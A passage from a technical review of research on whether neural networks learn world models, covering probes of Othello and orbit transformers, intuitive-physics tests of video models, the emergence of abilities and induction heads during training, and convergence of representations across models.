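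The same researchers gave random labels to Othello boards and fine-tuned networks to predict them. A network that organises games by their boards should quickly learn to give two games with the same board the same label. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 on this test, against 0.71 for one without pretraining. Pretraining improved this score for four other types of network, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart. They tended to treat different boards as the same when the legal next moves were the same. When the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained network to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

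This does not contradict the editing experiments, because Othello-GPT can use a board state to choose legal moves even if that state helps little with other tasks that need the board. But it does suggest that training preserves the parts of the state that affect the next token more reliably than the rest. In Shai and colleagues' small networks, however, the representations preserved distinctions that mattered only for later tokens.

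In *From Kepler to Newton*, a February 2026 reply to the orbit study, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attribute part of the failure to how the original study turned positions into tokens. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. In the trained model, a weighted sum of the numbers representing a token explained only 86 percent of the variance in position, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps. A network without a good measure of distance cannot compute a force that depends on it.

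Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on simpler orbits, using the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding noise to the inputs so that errors did not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. If r is the planet's position relative to the sun and Δt is a short time step, then

next r ≈ 2·(current r) − (previous r) + (Δt)²·acceleration

and the acceleration depends only on the current position. A network that sees two positions has to work out the acceleration, whereas one that sees 100 can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve. Linear probes found both:

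| Positions the network can see | Force, read by a linear probe (R²) | Shape of the ellipse, read by a linear probe (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions predicted better because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The ellipse is a real regularity of orbits, so this network learned something true about them, though not the force law that produces them. Training on next-token loss doesn't favor learning the force law when fitting an ellipse predicts better.

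The reply shows that the original failure was not inevitable, but Liu and colleagues just read the force from the network. They did not edit the force or adapt the network to a new task, and they only speculate that a network using forces would cope better with unfamiliar orbits. They also had to limit the network to two positions, which required knowing what kind of law governs the motion.

### Surprise at impossible events

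Long before children learn Newton's laws, they expect a toy that rolls behind a screen to come out on the other side. Psychologists study this by showing infants possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted the method to V-JEPA, Meta's video model. They measured

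surprise = distance between the predicted and the actual representation of the next frames

and counted an answer as correct if the impossible clip in a pair got the higher value. Nobody had trained V-JEPA to tell possible from impossible events. It was right on 98 percent of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, 66 percent in a second benchmark, GRASP, and 62 percent in a third, InfLevel-lab. Guessing gives 50 percent.

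VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks on all three. So did two models trained mainly on text, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though they were tested differently, by being asked which clip was impossible. V-JEPA scored above chance after training on just 128 hours of video. It was good at detecting objects that vanish or change shape, but not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting impossible collisions or objects that pass through each other.

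*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a later, harder test made up of 1,416 realistic clips created with a video-game engine. In these clips, obstacles or camera movements temporarily hide the objects. Each scene comes in four versions, arranged so that an outcome that is possible in one pair is impossible in the other. For example, a ball can roll straight on along an empty path, but not if a brick stands in the way. A model therefore cannot succeed by learning which kinds of motion look odd.

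| System | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos, which predicts compressed video tokens | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | not tested here | 96.4 |

Each figure is the model's best result from several runs, so it overstates typical performance. The table weakens two conclusions from the earlier study. V-JEPA's near-perfect score did not carry over to realistic scenes. Cosmos also came close to V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys, so predicting learned representations is not the only way to score high on that test. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher.

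### What the prediction error responds to

Two studies from autumn 2026 explain part of the drop. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is normal above the platform and impossible above the gap, but V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher for stopping in both cases. The error depended on how the ball moved, and it matched what was physically possible only above the gap.

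A fixed cut-off on prediction error, chosen on separate clips, wrongly marked about 69 percent of possible events as impossible. In another set of clips, freezing the video on a single frame usually raised the error, while changing the colours throughout lowered it. V-JEPA 2's representations still held some physical information, since a linear probe on them could tell possible from impossible clips in IntPhys 2 with 58 percent accuracy, against 49 percent for VideoMAE 2.

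Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested what V-JEPA 2 retains about a hidden object. They hid a moving ball and compared the model's prediction for the hidden region with the representations of two complete videos, one in which the ball continued and one in which it vanished. For the middle-sized of the three released versions, the prediction was closer to the video in which the ball continued in 92 percent of scenes at first, but in none 0.27 seconds later. For a stationary ball, the figure averaged 41 percent.

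The problem was in V-JEPA 2's predictor, since a probe on the encoder's representations of the complete videos detected perfectly whether the ball was there. The ball's reappearance at the end of the clip changed the prediction only for the moment just before it, so the predictor seems to fill gaps mainly from their immediate surroundings. This may come from training, where something is usually visible next to every gap. The result also depends partly on the test. When the researchers also hid 90 percent of the rest of the picture, as in training, the middle-sized version kept the ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds.

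A little extra training fixed this failure. Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on generated clips of a ball entering a box that later opens. The share of scenes in which it predicted that the ball was still in the box rose from 5 to 100 percent. Its IntPhys score rose from 84 to 93 percent, but training on clips without boxes also raised the score. A model can therefore do well on IntPhys without keeping track of hidden objects, which makes the benchmark a poor guide to whether it has a world model. Predicting representations does not rule out this ability, because further training on ordinary video, with a suitable choice of which regions to hide, let the model keep track of moving objects for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds.

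### Generated videos and the laws of motion

Video generators offer a more direct test, because researchers can measure how objects move in the videos. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained generators on videos whose motion followed known rules. The models produced correct motion in new videos within the range of the training examples, but outside that range they copied the nearest training example and got the motion wrong. The models matched examples by colour first, then by size, velocity and shape. By this ordering, a model trained on red balls and blue squares would tend to treat a blue ball like a blue square. Kang and colleagues concluded that making the models larger is not enough for them to discover physical laws.

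Commercial generators have improved since then, but not always in this respect. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) found in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* that balls in most models' videos fell about as fast as they would on the Moon or Mars. A ball takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre on Earth and 1.1 seconds on the Moon. The models also broke Galileo's principle that all objects fall at the same rate, because a ball dropped from higher up fell a shorter distance in the same time than one dropped from lower down. Fine-tuning one generator on 100 examples largely corrected both errors. A hundred clips are hardly enough to teach mechanics from scratch, so the tuning may have brought out regularities the model had already learned. It may instead have taught a narrow correction for falling balls, and tests on other kinds of motion would be needed to tell which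 happened.

The internal states of video generators contain more information about physics than their videos show. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a video step by step. They ran this process backwards on existing clips to recover the internal states that would have produced them. Linear probes on these states distinguished possible from impossible clips in IntPhys and InfLevel with up to 81 percent accuracy, against 71 percent for V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input scored 50 percent, so the networks themselves had computed the difference.

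This undercuts the idea that only models that predict representations learn intuitive physics. But the evidence again comes mostly from reading information out of the network with probes. Although Esmati and colleagues added noise to parts of the network to see which ones mattered, they judged the resulting videos with the same probes.

A generator may also have learned a law but lack the information to apply it. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) adapted six generators to show a hanging object during an earthquake, and measured the object's position in millimetres. Training with only the ordinary loss for generating video could teach a model a fairly complex law of motion, but the model failed to make the object swing when it started from a single frame. A single frame shows where the object hangs but not how fast it is moving, and the next position depends on both.

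## Why do some abilities appear suddenly during training?

Othello-GPT chose moves almost at random at the start of training and followed the rules by the end. Researchers can find out when a network changed in this way if its developers saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights taken at intervals during training. When researchers test a language model's checkpoints on one narrow skill, the score often stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, even though the loss on ordinary text falls smoothly throughout.

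People call this emergence, a word they use for two different things. Emergence with scale means that large models have an ability that small ones lack, while emergence during training means that later checkpoints of a single model have an ability that earlier ones lack. An ability can emerge during training without emerging with scale if models of every size acquire it abruptly at some point. Neither is the same as grokking, in which a network starts to get new examples right long after it has fitted its training examples.

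### The smooth curve

The loss of a language model falls so regularly with size that researchers describe it with a formula, called a scaling law:

loss ∝ N^(−α)

where N is the number of weights. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured α = 0.083 for six models from Pythia, a family of public language models that come in many sizes. (They left out a seventh and larger model, which did not fit the trend.) At that rate, doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by about 6 percent, and halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many weights. Similar laws relate the loss to the amount of training text. Nothing in these curves suggests that any ability arrives suddenly.

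In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because extending the curve for smaller models would not have predicted them. A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that these jumps are often a "mirage" created by how researchers score the answers.

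Suppose the answer to a problem is ten tokens long, and a program gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability of each right token | Loss on the ten tokens (bits) | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.11 |
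| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.90 |

The first two columns improve gradually, but a graph of the last column makes the ability seem to appear suddenly. This jump matters to anyone who uses the model, because a sum with nine of its ten digits correct is still wrong. It isn't evidence, though, that anything changed abruptly inside the network.

Scoring does not explain every sudden jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schaeffer's group found that 8 percent of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, still jumped under gentler measures. The argument about ten-token answers also does not apply when the answer is a single token and researchers record its probability.

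### Induction heads

The best-studied jump inside language models is the appearance of induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. They are a type of attention head, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. If a text contains "atten" followed by "tion", and "atten" comes up again later, an induction head attends to the earlier "tion" and raises the probability that "tion" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, including parts of names that never occurred in the training data.

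The mechanism usually takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer adds information to each position about the token before it. The induction head, in a later layer, then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic showed that induction heads form abruptly early in training, and that during the same short period models become much better at using earlier text. They argued that these heads are the main source of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt later attributed learning from worked examples to a different set of heads.

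Each part of this mechanism is of little use for the task without the other, which may be why training takes so long to find it. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied a simple system with the same property. The strength R of a skill is the product of two weights, a·b, one in each layer, and R = 1 means that the network has fully learned the skill. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. While both are near zero, neither changes much, but as they grow, each speeds up the other. The strength at time t is

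R(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/R₀ − 1)·e^(−t/τ))

where R₀ is the strength at the start and τ is a period that gets longer the rarer the skill is in the training data. If R₀ is 0.01, the skill reaches a tenth of its full strength after 2.4τ and nine tenths after 6.8τ. If R₀ is 0.0001, these times are 7.0τ and 11.4τ. The rise takes 4.4τ in both cases, but the wait before it is three times as long, so the skill that started weaker seems to appear more suddenly.

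A formula from Nam and colleagues predicted when a small network would learn each of five skills, after they set one constant by observing another small network learn a single skill. The formula needed this extra constant because a real network has to discover skills as well as strengthen them, while their mathematical model starts with the skills built in and only has to strengthen them.

### Many steps in one curve

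Michaud and colleagues proposed that all learning in a language model might consist of such steps. On their account, a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, such as a fact or a short procedure, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a piece or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. They assume that the k-th most useful piece helps predict a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). After n pieces, the loss that remains to be removed is the sum of all later pieces' shares, which is proportional to n^(−α).

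If α = 1, the first piece helps with 61 percent of the tokens, the second with 15 percent and the third with 7 percent. Learning one piece leaves 39 percent of the removable loss, learning ten leaves 5.8 percent, and learning a hundred leaves 0.6 percent. When the model learns a piece, the loss on the tokens that depend on it drops suddenly, but the total loss looks smooth because it is the sum of many drops of shrinking size. If every piece takes up the same number of weights, the number of pieces learned grows in proportion to N, which gives the scaling law.

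To check that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 small problems, some much more frequent than others. Each input had 100 random bits, plus extra bits that identified the problem. The answer was whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order from the most frequent problem to the least, while the total loss followed a power law.

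The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. This fits the theory if predicting most tokens takes several pieces, but ordinary gradual learning would look the same. The study also had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops may be chance.

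Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 tokens into 400 groups by which weight changes would improve a model's prediction of each token. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The groups' sizes, ranked from largest to smallest, followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicts −1.08, and the difference is within the method's uncertainty of at least 0.2. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

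The theory also assumes that frequencies follow a power law. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) derives a power law from percolation theory, the mathematics of clusters that form by chance on a grid. In Brill's model, data points that need the same function are neighbours in a cluster. When links between neighbours are just common enough for one giant cluster to form, the cluster sizes follow a power law. For data with many dimensions, this gives α = 1, although measured exponents are often near 0.1. Brill measures a model's size by its effective degrees of freedom instead of its number of weights, and does not settle how to convert one into the other.

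Averages can hide sudden jumps in some skills. In 2025 Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra published a method for finding breakthroughs beneath a smooth loss curve without a prepared list of skills, and found that they are frequent. For example, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, in *In-Context Algebra* (2025), trained a transformer on strings of 200 facts such as "kb = i", in which each letter stands for an element of a small algebraic system and changes its meaning from one string to the next. The network could answer about 90 percent of the questions by copying from earlier in the string. Accuracy on the rest stayed low for a while, then rose abruptly as the network learned other methods, such as finding the element that leaves all others unchanged. That jump would raise the average score over all questions by at most about ten percentage points.

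### The same model, trained ten times

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated what changes inside a language model when an ability appears. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten versions of each size that have different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights.

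Each test used a single prompt. In the copying test, the prompt was a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. In the other tests, the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, or complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to ...". The researchers dated each ability to the first checkpoint where the model's top prediction was the right token.

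All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to copy, but some smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned at widely different points in training, though larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

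Answer length cannot explain this jump, since only one token counted. Probability can still make a steady change look sudden, because it changes fastest in the middle of its range. If the logarithm of the odds on the right token rises steadily from −4 to 4, its probability goes from 2 to 98 percent, with most of that increase in the middle half of the rise.

Baherwani and colleagues then tried to produce the ability early:

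1. They gave the prompt to the checkpoint just after the ability arrived, and recorded how each attention head spread its attention over the tokens.
2. They gave the same prompt to the checkpoint just before, but forced one head to use its later attention pattern. All the weights stayed as they were.
3. They measured how much this raised the probability of the right token, and repeated the test for every head.
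4. They forced the 16 heads with the largest effects to use their later patterns all at once.

The last step recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. In the copying task, two of these heads had spread their attention almost evenly before the jump. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model had to copy. In the sentence about Mary and John, one head moved from putting much of its attention on "John" to putting most of it on "Mary". The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do most of the computation the task needs, and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

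Some of this recovery comes from the method itself, because the researchers chose the 16 heads by how much they helped on that prompt. They also found that a single model solved different prompts for the same task at different times. The model therefore doesn't learn to copy on all prompts at once, and a curve averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually than the curve for one. In the 410-million-weight models, the sets of 16 heads for two copying prompts overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with 5 percent for sets chosen at random. The models are very small by current standards and the abilities are simple, so abilities such as multi-step reasoning may emerge differently.

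### Why the right pattern is hard to find

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also used artificial tasks with known patterns. In one task, the network saw 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more. Each output bit showed whether the sum of three of the input bits was odd or even. The loss fell in steps, and at each step the network learned to predict one more output bit. At one step the researchers examined closely, two heads stopped spreading their attention evenly and focused on the right input bits. Networks with different random seeds learned the output bits in different orders.

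Knowing two of the three relevant bits doesn't help predict whether their sum is odd or even, because the third bit can make it either. An attention head that has found only part of the pattern therefore does little to reduce the loss, so training has only a weak gradient to follow. When researchers pushed the network's attention towards the right positions, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

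The number of possible patterns probably matters too. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. With 16 input bits, the task was hardest when about half of them were relevant. With 32, networks almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 steps unless only one bit or all 32 were relevant. Adding heads consistently helped, and Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for patterns independently. That would explain why larger models, which have more heads, acquire abilities earlier and more reliably.

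### Runs that succeed or fail outright

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that solved most problems and one that solved few. The share that solved most problems rose gradually with network size, which changes the argument about whether abilities emerge suddenly with scale.

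Suppose that each run scores either 0 or 100, and that 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent of runs succeed at four increasing network sizes. The average score then rises fairly steadily, from 10 to 30, 60 and 90. But a researcher who trains one network of each size might see 0, 0, 100 and 100, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. Another might see 0, 100, 0 and 100. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that scores jumped suddenly with size under one random seed and followed a nearly straight line under another.

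The networks still formed two groups when the researchers replaced exact-answer scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so harsh scoring did not create the groups. There was also a real minimum size, because networks with fewer than three layers did not manage the longer sums. But many networks above the minimum failed too, so the size at which most runs succeed is a poor guide to the smallest size that can work.

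Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated repeated runs. 80 times, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, then continued its training on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the data, one group of models scored near 0 percent because they did not answer in the required form, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. All 80 copies of the version with 1.5 billion weights scored around or above that level. The experiment mostly tests whether models relearn how to answer a multiple-choice question, which is a much narrower ability than knowing the answers.

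A failed run may also have learned a different rule. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Every question in the training data fitted two rules, one based on the grammar of the sentence and one based only on the order of the words. On sentences where the rules disagree, most six-layer networks were right every time and some were wrong every time. Since both rules fit the training questions, training on them does not correct a network that has learned the wrong one.

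Zhao and colleagues therefore disagree with both sides of the dispute. Each network either has the ability or lacks it, so the jump is more than an effect of scoring, but the network size at which it appears on a graph depends partly on luck.

### An order that different models share

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that different models learn skills in very similar orders, so the timing is not pure luck. They wrote 91 short tasks and tested checkpoints from four families of models, with between 410 million and 13 billion weights. For each model, they noted when its accuracy on each task first passed 80 percent, and they compared these orders between every pair of models.

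Rank correlation is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.81 over the 45 possible pairs of ten models, and the lowest value was 0.64. The paper describes only nine of these models; the tenth is a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. The model families had different training data, and two of the models came from the same developer, but one had learned mainly from code and the other from ordinary language.

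All the models first learned to copy and to work out whom a pronoun refers to in simple sentences. They next learned to change letters to capitals, then to change word forms, such as "run" to "running", and then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge. They learned multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning last, if at all. Liu and colleagues call this shared order an implicit curriculum because nobody arranged the training text from easy to hard.

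Thirty-eight of the tasks combined simpler ones. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires both changing the word form and capitalizing it. In 54 of 76 checks, models learned the combined task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 they learned it before one part, and in 3, all of which involved picking out a first letter, they learned it before both. Part of this order may come from the scoring. If a model gets each of two steps right 85 percent of the time, it gets both right about 72 percent of the time, so it passes the 80 percent mark on the parts before it does on the combined task.

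The agreement also depends on how one defines arrival. Liu and colleagues tried a relative definition, under which a skill arrives when the model reaches a fixed fraction of its own best score on that task. Across 36 pairs, the average correlation was 0.86 when arrival meant 50 percent accuracy and 0.53 when it meant half of the model's best score. They write that the consistency holds only for fixed thresholds, though a correlation of 0.53 still shows some agreement. They suggest that the relative definition means little for weak models, since a model whose best score on a task is 10 percent would count as having learned it at 5 percent.

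The fixed thresholds probably make the agreement look somewhat stronger than it is. Tasks that a model never learned tied for last place in its order, so two models that failed the same hard tasks counted as agreeing on all of them. This is real agreement about which tasks are hard, but it gives no information about when models learn them.

### A formula for the arrival of induction heads

Researchers can predict before training starts when one skill, the pattern copying done by induction heads, will appear. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models in many configurations. To detect induction heads, they gave each model a random string of 50 tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly each head attended from a token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first.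 Because the strings were random, the models could not rely on knowledge of the language.

The number of updates to the weights before induction heads formed fitted

updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of text passages in each batch and C, the context length, is the number of tokens in each passage. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. With passages of 2,048 tokens it gives about 1,820, or 35 percent fewer. Each update then covers twice as much text, however, so the model reads about 60 million tokens instead of 46 million before the heads appear.

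Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. Model size made no significant difference, and three seeds gave nearly the same times. Baherwani and colleagues did find that larger models acquired abilities earlier, but their tests required a model to rank the right token above all others, which took several heads. Aoyama and colleagues looked only at the attention of the single best head.

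The two studies also seem to disagree about long contexts. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, each bit of the answer depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row of a grid. Longer rows delayed learning, and with 512 cells no network made progress in 10,000 steps. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context puts more tokens and more repeated pairs into each update, which speeds up the formation of induction heads, but also adds distracting tokens that make it harder for a head to find the right one. In ordinary text, the speed-up seems to outweigh the distraction. The grid task kept the number of tokens per update fixed, so the networks did not get the benefit of larger updates.

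Induction heads also need the right kind of data. Aoyama and colleagues generated texts in which they controlled how often a token repeated an earlier one, and how often the repeat was followed by the same token as before. Their fitted boundary requires the same successor in about 37 percent of cases if about one token in ten is a repeat, and in about 89 percent if only one in a hundred is. Near the boundary, other properties of the text matter too. In a further experiment with nine artificial languages, one token in ten was a repeat and the same successor followed in 30 percent of cases. Heads formed only in the language where each word influenced the next, words fell into categories and a few words were very common. When the same successor followed in only 10 percent of cases, heads formed in none of the languages. Earlier formation is not necessarily better, since the configurations with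 the earliest heads did not end up with the lowest loss.

### How random times fit a regular order

Nam and colleagues' formula shows how luck can change the times a good deal and the order only a little. A skill reaches half its full strength at

t = τ · ln(1/R₀ − 1)

The starting strength R₀ depends on the random starting weights, and the logarithm dampens its effect. The frequency of the skill enters through τ, which multiplies the whole expression. Suppose that chance puts R₀ anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.01:

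| Skill | τ | Earliest and latest time of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4.6 to 9.2 |
| B, two thirds as frequent as A | 1.5 | 6.9 to 13.8 |
| C, a tenth as frequent as A | 10 | 46 to 92 |

The same skill can appear twice as late in one training run as in another. If skills A and B are usually learned at about the same time and C much later, runs may learn A and B in either order, but C always comes last. The 91 tasks range from copying a string to multi-step arithmetic, so most pairs of tasks are more like A and C than A and B. The overall order therefore stays much the same across runs, even if many neighbouring tasks swap places.

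The spacing of the checkpoints also hides some of the randomness. Liu and colleagues used checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart, which is about 9,500 steps for Pythia models, since they read about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps. A difference of a few thousand steps between two seeds would often not show up.

This account explains why some skills appear late better than it explains why others never appear. The formula implies that a network eventually learns every skill, but some of the networks Zhao and colleagues trained never learned to add longer numbers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a small network lacks room for every ability, so chance determines which ones it acquires. If so, networks trained from different random seeds should differ most in skills that are seldom useful, and there is some evidence that they do.

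Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of five Pythia training runs at each of five model sizes. Between steps 16 and 256 the runs became more alike, because all were learning how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, as each began to use the surrounding text in its own way, and slowly became more alike again from about the time that induction heads formed. Their loss on text fell throughout. By the end, the runs agreed closely on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". On rare tokens, they agreed less than they had before training, when all gave every token nearly the same probability. The larger models became alike again faster, and the smallest hardly did so at all. Forecasts of a new model's abilities based on these regularities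 should therefore be more successful for skills that the training text uses constantly than for rare ones.

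## Do different models, and brains, arrive at the same representations?

Two Pythia models that differ only in their random seed make similar predictions for common words, though their internal representations could still differ. Matching representations would be more surprising in networks that share neither data nor design, such as a language model trained only on text and an image encoder trained only on pictures.

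### How to compare two representations

To compare the representations of two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and check which inputs each network represents as similar. They don't compare the representations number by number, because the 300th number in one has no counterpart in the other. To compare an image encoder with a language model, they give one a photograph and the other its caption.

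One measure counts shared neighbours:

score = average over i of |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Aᵢ is the set of k photographs that the image encoder places nearest to photograph i, and Bᵢ is the set of k captions that the language model places nearest to caption i. With k = 10, photograph i scores 0.3 if three of the photographs in Aᵢ have their captions in Bᵢ. On 1,024 photographs, unrelated representations score 10/1,023 on average, or about 0.01.

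Another method finds the rotation Q that minimises Σ‖aᵢ − Q·bᵢ‖², where aᵢ represents a photograph and bᵢ its caption. It then applies Q to new captions and counts how often a photograph's own caption lands nearest to it. A rotation preserves all distances, so a perfect fit is much stronger evidence of similarity than shared neighbours are. The test needs new pairs because a rotation of 384 numbers has 73,536 adjustable quantities, enough to fit a few hundred pairs by chance.

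A third measure, CKA, compares all the similarities at once:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how alike two representations are by comparing the similarities they give to the same pairs of inputs, measured from their averages. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this score can be high even when the representations are unrelated. If two networks each output d unrelated random numbers for each of n inputs, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for 1,024 numbers and 0.89 for 8,192, so wider networks look more alike. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 384 scores, any of which could be high by chance.

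Their correction shuffles the captions so that each photograph gets a wrong one, repeats the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, and notes the score that only 5 percent of shuffles exceed. Then

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

and anything below the threshold counts as zero. An impressive 0.5 becomes 0.17 if the threshold is 0.4.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

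*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on one "shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of the world on a wall, and in this analogy the shadows are pictures and texts.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models to converge on the same representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more varied data narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which should stop a large network from using its extra capacity to learn an unusual one.

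For an idealised world they have a proof. Contrastive learners that treat things occurring close together in time as positive pairs end up with

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a)·P(b)) ] + constant

If dogs appear in 10 percent of scenes, leads in 5 percent and both in 4 percent, the ratio is 0.04/(0.10 × 0.05) = 8, or 3 bits. A learner trained on pictures and one trained on words would both arrive at 3 bits if every event had exactly one picture and exactly one description. Real descriptions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues point out that no picture can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech."

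Huh and colleagues compared existing networks. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many downstream tasks had more similar representations than weaker ones. On photographs and captions from Wikipedia, better language models shared more neighbours with better vision models, and longer, more detailed captions increased this overlap. But the highest score was only 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. They left open whether this reflects strong agreement plus noise or mostly different structure.

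*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a philosophical paper, accepts that representations align but argues that they cannot converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not itself a representation. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but it is weaker against the formula above, which specifies exactly which similarities the learners should share.

### Neighbours or distances?

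When Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, much of the convergence measured by CKA disappeared. The correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in how close they place them. They named this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

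That comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and does not depend on exact distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* For each network, they linked the two closest inputs, then kept adding the shortest link that joined two separate groups until all 1,024 inputs were connected. The resulting 1,023 links span the whole collection, and the score is the share of links that two networks have in common. Like the neighbour score, it rose with model size, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. So the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

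They then asked the networks to agree on lengths too, and gave each shared link the weight

weight = exp(−|ln(length in one / length in the other)| / τ)

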